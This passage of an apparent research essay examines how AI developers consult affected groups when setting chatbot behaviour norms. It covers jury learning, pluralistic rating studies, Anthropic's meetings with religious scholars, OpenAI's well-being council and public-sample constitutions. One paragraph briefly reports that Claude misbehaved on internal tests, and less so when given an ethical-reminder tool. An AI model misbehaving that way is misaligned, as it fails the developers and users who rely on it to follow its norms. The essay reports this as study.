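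Including patients also didn't broaden the list of questions in every respect. Only the physicians' group wrote a question about the consequences of having a scan, such as its cost and its effect on quality of life. The group with patients discussed some of these consequences but left them out of its formal questions.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that guideline developers should treat patient involvement as essential. Their experiment had only one group of each kind, which is too few to support that conclusion. It better supports the more limited claim that the patient and carers raised the need to plan ahead, and that the outcomes only their group proposed relate to that need. However, the physicians in that group also influenced the choice of time points.

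In the experiment, the patient and carers strongly favoured having a diagnosis. The woman from the Alzheimer's Association warned that they were unusual and that "Not everybody takes that position of wanting to know." All the lay members came through one regional chapter of her organisation, and none represented people who would rather not be told. Four people from an affected group therefore left out one side of what may be the most important disagreement about the scan.

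In *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, a later case study of a guideline group with similar lay members, Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019) argue for combining panel seats with wider consultation. Consulting more patients would have been one way to find those who didn't want to know.

Patients now take part in developing guidelines more often, but their involvement can be slight. Synnot, MacPherson and colleagues, in *The Extent and Nature of Lived Experience Engagement*, reviewed Australian guidelines from 2014 to 2025. Most reported involving people with lived experience in some way, but the vast majority did not report extensive involvement. Pfisterer‐Heise, Orduhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, cite a 2018 study in which only 58% of Germany's evidence- and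 consensus-based guidelines had included a patient. Researchers have not settled how much difference participation makes. Lytvyn, Petkovic and colleagues (2024) plan a systematic review of that question in *Protocol: Assessing the impact of interest-holder engagement on guideline development*.

### Simulated juries

AI researchers have mostly studied varied raters rather than panels that meet. The best-known example is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). A standard classifier for toxic comments learns from ratings that its developers have already merged into one verdict per comment, so it tends to reproduce the majority's view. Gordon and his colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each rater would score a comment from 0 to 4.

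The user allocates twelve jury seats, for example by race, gender and politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit this allocation from the raters in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. Drawing many juries matters because two juries with the same mix can reach different verdicts, as happened with Shekelle's panels of real people.

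The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data would imply, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

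The more varied jury may account for only part of the change in one decision in seven, because the comparison also changed the prediction method. In a separate test that kept the raters the same, the researchers predicted the average ratings of comments that ten people had judged. The jury model's average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts would therefore probably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original jury mix. Running a jury with that mix through the same system would have shown how many.

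Another of the paper's tests is more relevant to single representatives. The standard classifier's predictions of individual raters' judgements were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model given only each rater's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model, which was also given the rater's identity, was off by 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement came from the group information. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't test a version given only the rater's identity, so even this share might overstate what group membership adds.

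Jury learning shows that a decision can depend on whose judgements go into it, but not that the moderators' juries were closer to the views of any affected group. The jurors never met, and nobody asked whether the changed verdicts were better.

### Training models on different people's ratings

More recently, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when trained on ratings from different groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on gender-related topics for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

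Models trained on ratings from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved toxicity scores by 3.4 points. The models were fairly small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the raters themselves might not prefer a model that scores better. But unlike the jury comparison, this experiment changed the raters while keeping the method constant.

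Members of the same group disagreed with each other a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. That is more agreement than Chance and colleagues found among people judging slurs aimed at their own group, but one member would still be a poor guide to the rest of the group.

The researchers also found that training models on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on the majority's verdict. A developer who recruits a varied panel can therefore lose much of the benefit by using only the majority's verdict.

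A varied panel's ratings can contain evidence that a model fits one group poorly, but pooling them can hide it, even when every rating is kept. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a way to test whether a language model preserves the signal that human raters share, and applies it to 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool of raters. When the researchers required a model to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B did. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna all failed among Latino and Latina raters. A single failed group out of 13 could be partly due to chance, but all three models failed in the same one.

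### Variety on paper

Panel members from different demographic groups may still judge a norm alike. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines how people labelled tweets as sexist or not. About 92% of the variance came from differences between the tweets. Neither gender nor age made a significant difference to the labels, but ethnicity did. The odds of a "sexist" label were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters, and about half as high for Latino raters as for White raters. Balancing a panel by gender would therefore have changed little, even for a question about sexism, while balancing it by ethnicity could have changed a lot.

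*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarises a 2023 analysis of eight datasets, which similarly found that traits such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. Combinations of traits may explain more, as *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that they contribute substantially to explaining raters' judgements where single traits had not.

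People with similar backgrounds can also disagree sharply. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three psychiatrists who used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings depend on the reply and near 0 when they depend mostly on the rater or on chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained coherent but different clinical philosophies, which led them to rate the same replies differently. A developer that relied on one of them might mistake that psychiatrist's philosophy for the view of the profession.

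Variety of judgement matters most for borderline cases. Li and colleagues found more disagreement about moderately or fairly harmful requests than about plainly innocent ones. One divisive question was which objects academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A varied panel could add a good deal to a norm on answering that question, though it will add little to a norm against helping someone traffic children.

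### What variety costs and what it buys

In Armstrong's experiment, the group with patients met for 4 hours and 11 minutes, 76 minutes longer than the physicians alone. It used some of that time to write plain-language versions of the questions, which the physicians forgot to do. *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care* cites earlier research suggesting that people accept the results of mixed panels more readily, but that such panels find it harder to reach consensus. If a panel is meant to reveal disagreement, slower consensus is partly a sign that it is doing so.

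Longer discussions can also be more thorough and accurate. In 2006, the psychologist Samuel Sommers reported an experiment in which six-person mock juries considered the trial of a Black defendant. Juries with four White and two Black members deliberated longer than all-White juries, discussed more of the facts and made fewer factual errors. White jurors on the mixed juries were more accurate than those on all-White juries, so the improvement didn't come only from the Black jurors' contributions.

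Research on work teams is less encouraging. In 2007, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz combined the results of many studies and found that teams did better when their members differed in job-related ways, such as expertise. Differences in traits such as age, sex and race had no significant relationship with performance. Members' race or sex gave them no special knowledge of most of those teams' tasks, so the finding is weaker evidence about panels discussing norms that directly affect their members.

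A varied panel can also make a decision more acceptable without improving it. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo showed this in a 2019 survey experiment about a legislative committee on sexual harassment policy. Americans saw the committee's procedure as more legitimate when it had equal numbers of women and men. Having women on the committee also made people, particularly men, more accepting of decisions that went against women's interests. A developer could win acceptance for a harmful norm by announcing that a diverse panel had reviewed it. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the panel represented anybody well, unless the people accepting the norm know what the panel recommended and what the developer changed.

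### Comparing one person with a panel

No published study appears to have compared a single representative with a varied panel on an AI behaviour norm. Gordon and colleagues compared simulated juries with a standard classifier. Ali and colleagues included a training set that kept only the first rater's judgement of each reply, but the first rater varied between replies, so the data still came from many people. Armstrong and colleagues compared having four lay members with having none.

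Research on real trials suggests that including even one person from an affected group can change outcomes. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied felony trials in two Florida counties for a 2012 paper. When everyone in the pool of potential jurors was White, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person, though that person didn't always end up on the jury. The study compared pools that had no Black members with pools that had at least one, so it can't show what a second or third would have added.

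An experiment on behaviour norms could copy a design from medicine. For *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) organised 135 family doctors and 42 mental health professionals into 16 groups, and systematically varied several features of the groups to separate their effects. A researcher studying the insulin norm could recruit 20 single representatives, 20 panels of five people from the same support group, and 20 panels of five people with different experiences. Comparing the two kinds of panel would isolate the effect of variety, and having 20 of each would show how much panels of the same kind differ. But the experiment would need 220 people, which is more than many affected groups could spare.

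A developer can get part of the answer from a panel it already plans to hold. Before the first meeting, each member independently lists every problem they can find in the draft. Suppose five members find 3, 4, 2, 5 and 3 problems, with nine different ones in total. One member chosen at random would have found 3.4 of the nine on average. The developer can then check which of the nine it can reproduce by testing the model, and which new problems emerge in discussion. If the five lists are nearly identical, one person may have been enough for this norm, or the developer may have recruited people who were too alike. Interviewing a few people from outside the panel's networks would help it tell which.

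## Testing real consultations against these standards

Enough is public about four consultations by AI developers to judge what each could support. In 2026, Anthropic met religious thinkers to discuss Claude's character, and OpenAI updated its council of well-being advisers about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The other two sampled the public. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot, and in 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked a chatbot's replies for OpenAI.

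Five questions are enough for a first check:

1. Which kind of claim did the developer want: that a harm exists, how many people share a view, or that a group consents?
2. Whom did it invite, and how did it find them?
3. Which differences inside the affected group did the participants cover?
4. Did anyone publish the dissent?
5. What changed in the norm?

The first answer sets the standard for the others, because each kind of claim needs different support.

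| | Anthropic's religious meetings | OpenAI's well-being council | 2023 public sample | 2025 public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim sought | Advice on character | Expert warnings of harm | How many accept a principle | How people rank replies |
| Who took part | Scholars and clergy, by email and referral | Experts the company picked | 1,002 US adults, through a survey company | About 1,000 people who read English |
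| Differences covered | Between traditions; within them, not publicly known | Professional fields; otherwise not publicly known | Age, gender, income and region | Country, age, gender, race, education and AI use |
| Dissent published | By some participants | Only through the press | Yes, as votes | Yes, as data |
| Change in the norm | Not publicly known | Launch delayed; council's influence not publicly known | One principle adopted | Some changes adopted |

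"Not publicly known" doesn't mean that the developer did badly. It means that outsiders can't check.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

On March 30 and 31, 2026, 15 Christian scholars met at least four Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, describes the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that a late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Latter-day Saint and Greek Orthodox participants. By May 19, Anthropic had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

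Anthropic mainly wanted advice on character, and said it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part, told Scientific American that the company can't write a rule for every case and so hopes to give Claude a disposition to behave well. Religious scholars are reasonable people to ask about that, and the company could learn from them without a representative sample of believers.

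Anthropic also used its meetings with religious scholars to raise the possibility that its models are conscious, according to Elizabeth Dias's New York Times report of September 29 (republished by The Indian Express as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*). Dias interviewed 20 participants and Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who led the effort. Olah told her that he doesn't know whether the models are conscious.

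Participants disagree about how hard Anthropic pressed the idea that Claude might be conscious. Rabbi Mois Navon, who attended in April, told The Indian Express that staff implied a very high probability that Claude is conscious. Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist, told the same newspaper that nobody was trying to push participants towards a conclusion. Both may be describing their own conversations accurately, since Anthropic held many meetings and calls.

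Camosy was one of the first people Olah approached. Olah wanted a "safe person" to discuss AI consciousness with, and he arranged an introduction through the philosopher Peter Singer. Cootsona was invited by email, and Green was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Several of the fifteen scholars at the March meeting belonged to Cootsona's organisation. Recruiting by referral tends to bring in people who know each other, so the group may have supplied far fewer than fifteen independent views.

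Picking Camosy because he seemed open-minded was a sensible way to begin an awkward conversation, but it makes his willingness to discuss machine consciousness poor evidence about Catholic theologians in general. The choice did not determine his conclusion, which was that current models have no significant moral status, meaning that people don't owe them much consideration for their own sake.

Some Christians had advised Anthropic before the March and April meetings. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published on January 21, lists fifteen outside reviewers in its acknowledgements. Willison (2026) noticed that two of them are Catholic clergy, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe. They could explain Catholic teaching, but not what lay Catholics want from a chatbot.

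Cootsona reports that Anthropic staff described an earlier discussion in which traditions disagreed about how Claude should respond to a user in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that she is a child of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist thinker had said the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both answers, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

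Claude may not need to integrate the two answers, because it could follow the user's lead. If she has mentioned her parish priest, the Catholic answer might comfort her, while hearing that she has no soul could frighten her. But the affected group for this norm is people in despair, whatever their religion, and a theologian may know about despair only from books. One participant remembers meeting counsellors and mental health professionals at Anthropic, who would have known more. The participants' accounts don't mention anyone who was there because they had once confided in a chatbot while in despair.

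Loneliness raises the same problem. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i venture capitalist, spent two days at Anthropic in April. In *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, published by Religion News Service, she recalls a discussion of how to train the model to reduce loneliness, in which Baha'i, Confucian, Christian and Sikh participants agreed that people are made for community. A housebound man who talks to Claude every evening might agree but have a different idea of what would help.

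### Secrecy, praise and criticism

Many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, an ordinary precaution when a company shares such work. The March meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not reveal who said it, and can help them speak frankly. But Anthropic's public statement doesn't summarize where participants disagreed, so outsiders have to rely on the participants who chose to speak publicly.

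Navon, one of them, sent Anthropic a 35-page critique of the constitution from his tradition's perspective. He argued that nobody can reduce morality to a list of rules and that Claude would have to exercise judgement within a framework of values. He also asked whose values would shape the "human-like qualities" that Anthropic wants to cultivate. When the discussion turned to Claude's welfare, he told staff that if they believed Claude might be conscious, they were "nice slave owners". By his account, they acknowledged the problem and replied that every AI lab was doing the same, while Anthropic was at least being kind. It is not publicly known what Anthropic did with his critique.

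Most public accounts from participants are favourable. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, compared the atmosphere to a good college campus. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), DZ Kalman hopes that Silicon Valley is starting to treat religious wisdom as a way to understand people rather than as niche and divisive. Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral seriousness to improve the company's reputation. He thinks religious thinkers would quickly have spotted insincerity.

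These accounts are good evidence that the staff listened. But participants couldn't see what happened afterwards, and Green recalls that people in his meeting were unsure what to do with what they had heard. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives are sincere. She suggests looking at what companies do and at the incentives their business creates.

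The clearest result so far came after scholars of neuroscience and character formation told Anthropic that a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone feels pressure to do wrong. The company then ran an experiment in which Claude could call a tool during a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic has not yet worked out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. The experiment tested a way to get Claude to follow norms and did not change the norms themselves. Anthropic hoped that the conversations would also inform the constitution, but no resulting change to its text is publicly known.

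Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* criticises Anthropic for asking its guests what Claude should become and not what Claude's users should remain able to do, even though religious traditions hold a great deal of knowledge about forming people. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, told the essay's author that the company had not measured whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it. A better mix of guests wouldn't have fixed the question, because Anthropic chose it.

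Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises a more basic objection in Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, an Associated Press story from October 2026. He argues that the conventional view of religion as a rule book fits the scriptural religions, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, better than faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. A developer that tries to extract moral principles from every religion may therefore favour some traditions and distort others. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that mixing traditions will wear away what makes each distinctive.

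Keane's objection applies only partly to Anthropic. Anthropic's interest in mentors and habits comes closer to religion as people live it than a search for rules would, and its constitution relies more on judgement than on rules. But the company mostly invited scholars and clergy, whose work is to put religion into words. A Jewish woman who lights candles every Friday without believing in God might describe her religion differently from how a rabbi would. If Anthropic wants to know how Claude should talk to her, it should ask people like her as well.

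### One monk, one advocate and one apostle

Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk of the Ramakrishna order, leads the Vedanta Society of New York. In a video described in Hindustan Times' *San Francisco dinner and ‘morality push’*, he says Anthropic first asked him for an online interview and then flew him to San Francisco, where he signed a nondisclosure agreement. The newspaper could not verify the video.

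Swami Sarvapriyananda can explain Advaita Vedanta, a non-dualist school of Hindu philosophy, with authority. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Consults Vedanta Monk Swami Sarvapriyananda On AI Ethics, Consciousness And Alignment*, he says the school teaches that consciousness is already everywhere, so a machine would only have to reflect it. This idea is useful to a company that might otherwise assume consciousness has to come from a brain. Consulting one monk is enough to learn that the idea exists and that serious people hold it.

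He can't say how many Hindus share it. Philosophers of the Dvaita school, for example, hold that individual selves are truly distinct from each other and from God, and plenty of Hindus have no opinion on the matter. His place in the category is also less simple than it looks, because in the 1980s the Ramakrishna Mission asked Indian courts to recognise it as a minority religion separate from Hinduism, which would have given it more control over its schools. India's Supreme Court refused in 1995. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, says in the Associated Press story that the people who practised Hinduism and Buddhism didn't regard them as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived.

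A developer that guessed the monk's advice from a textbook on Vedanta could also easily have been wrong. His philosophy, Advaita, seems to leave room for conscious machines, but he told a conference in October that Claude is a machine and that people should treat it as one, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘We are machines, don’t worry about how we feel’*.

A single Sikh advocate would have similar limits. Suppose she works for a civil rights organisation and reports that a model described a turbaned Sikh man as Muslim. Her report is enough to show that the problem exists. She could also warn the developer that Sikhs use two versions of the Nanakshahi calendar. The 2003 version fixes Guru Gobind Singh's birthday on January 5, while in the version amended in 2010 the date varies from year to year. A model that gives one date as the only correct one will annoy people who follow the other version.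 But she couldn't say what share of Sikhs follow each version, or settle the question for them. The Akal Takht, the Sikh authority in Amritsar, approved the amended calendar, but the dispute continued.

The Salt Lake Tribune notes that Anthropic consulted an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. An apostle holds one of the highest offices in his Church, so like a Catholic bishop, he can state its teaching even where members disagree. But his presence at a meeting doesn't mean his Church has agreed to a norm. Father Ricky Manalo made a similar point when the Vatican invited Olah to help present the pope's document on AI. Roewe (2026), in *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?*, quotes him warning against treating the invitation as a Church blessing on Anthropic.

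### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI chose the members of its council on well-being and AI, whose backgrounds include psychology and cognitive neuroscience. They had strong reservations about adult mode, which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but in January 2026 OpenAI told them it was going ahead. The members were unanimous and furious, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times and based partly on unnamed sources. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use adult mode. One member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", mentioning users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

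Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to treat adults like adults, and other officials weren't comfortable banning sexual content for adults. Some employees thought the ban resembled old taboos on LGBT content. Altman had also suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. OpenAI planned to allow sexual content only in text, train the model not to encourage exclusive relationships with users, and monitor long-term effects.

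In March, OpenAI postponed the launch and said it was prioritizing other products. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. At one point, its age-estimation system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access, though many would never have asked for erotica. OpenAI said at the time that it still intended to release the feature.

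The delay addressed one of the council's worries, at least temporarily. That doesn't show that the council caused the delay, since engineers who saw the 12% figure would have had the same worry without outside advice.

The council's make-up and its power are separate problems. Suppose OpenAI had added a woman who wanted adult mode, a gay man who remembered when companies treated any mention of his life as obscene, a sixteen-year-old, and someone who had become dependent on a chatbot. The council would have covered more of the people the decision affected, and it might not have been unanimous, but OpenAI could have overruled it just as easily. If OpenAI had instead given the original members a veto, they could have blocked the decision, but the council would still have had no seats reserved for people with those experiences.

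Unanimity among people with similar training is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share the same assumptions. But the warning about minors was a claim that a particular harm could happen, and OpenAI's own error rate supported it, so the company had good reason to act on it regardless of how many advisers agreed.

A fair argument against giving such a council a veto is that its members don't answer to the adults whose choices they would restrict, and that OpenAI is responsible for the product. OpenAI could keep the final decision and still promise to answer a unanimous objection in writing before launch, and to let members publish the objection. Instead, the public learned of the objection from unnamed people who talked to a newspaper.

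### Principles from a public sample

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to let the public write norms. Researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. They aimed to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it on race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

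Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started with 21 examples from the researchers and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution couldn't change, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. They then calculated each statement's group-aware consensus:

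consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in group A agrees but only half of group B does, it scores 0.50, even though, with groups of equal size, 75% of people agree overall. The measure therefore penalises statements that one group dislikes. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723.

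About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

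In 2024, Anthropic took a principle on respecting disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. A general sample can therefore improve a norm for a minority, but this principle is too broad to determine how much a model should say about a stranger's face when a blind user asks who is in the room.

Group-aware consensus also protects opinion groups, which are not the same as affected groups. Suppose there are two opinion groups of 500 people, and 90% of each group agrees with a statement. Ten people with eating disorders, all in the same group, then realise that the statement would harm them and change their votes. Agreement in that group falls from 90% to 88%, and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.79, still well above the cut-off.

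In practice, even fewer of the ten would have voted on that statement. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 votes, and a group that makes up 1% of the sample would have cast one or two of them.

Participants mostly agreed with each other, partly because the statements were general. Nearly everyone can accept that a chatbot should be respectful, including people who would disagree about whether a particular reply was respectful. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply outside the United States.

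### Ranking replies for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about particular replies instead of principles. About 1,000 participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

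OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks, because choosing between two replies at random would match a person's preference half the time. OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had previously learned from data on human preferences. Its rankings may have matched participants' choices partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec.

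OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated process to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI published its data and the changes it had considered, so outsiders can check more of this process than they could of a private meeting. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

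OpenAI had a reason not to simply follow participants' preferences: participants had judged each reply by itself, without considering what might happen if millions of people received similar ones. OpenAI gives the example of judging erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance. The well-being council raised both concerns about adult mode a few months later. OpenAI needed the survey to measure how many participants preferred a certain kind of reply, and the council to explain what might go wrong.

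OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were common across the whole sample and left disagreement among participants for future research. This makes sense for a single set of defaults, but an overall average can hide a small group's disagreement. If 990 people agree with the Spec 80% of the time and ten people agree only 30% of the time, the average is 79.5%.

### Ten people in a thousand

If a group makes up 1% of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and its opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error for those ten people is:

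1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.31

A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of adults. If five of the ten accept a norm, the share of the whole group that accepts it could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. By chance, the sample could easily contain only five or six members. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, a developer would need 385 members of the group, which means surveying about 38,500 randomly chosen adults. Sampling the group directly would be cheaper, if a list of its members exists.

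A panel of twelve randomly chosen members would hardly be more precise, with a margin of error of 28 percentage points, but its members could question the norm itself. In OpenAI's survey, someone with an eating disorder could have ranked four replies about calories and explained her choice, but she couldn't have asked why the model was counting calories for her.
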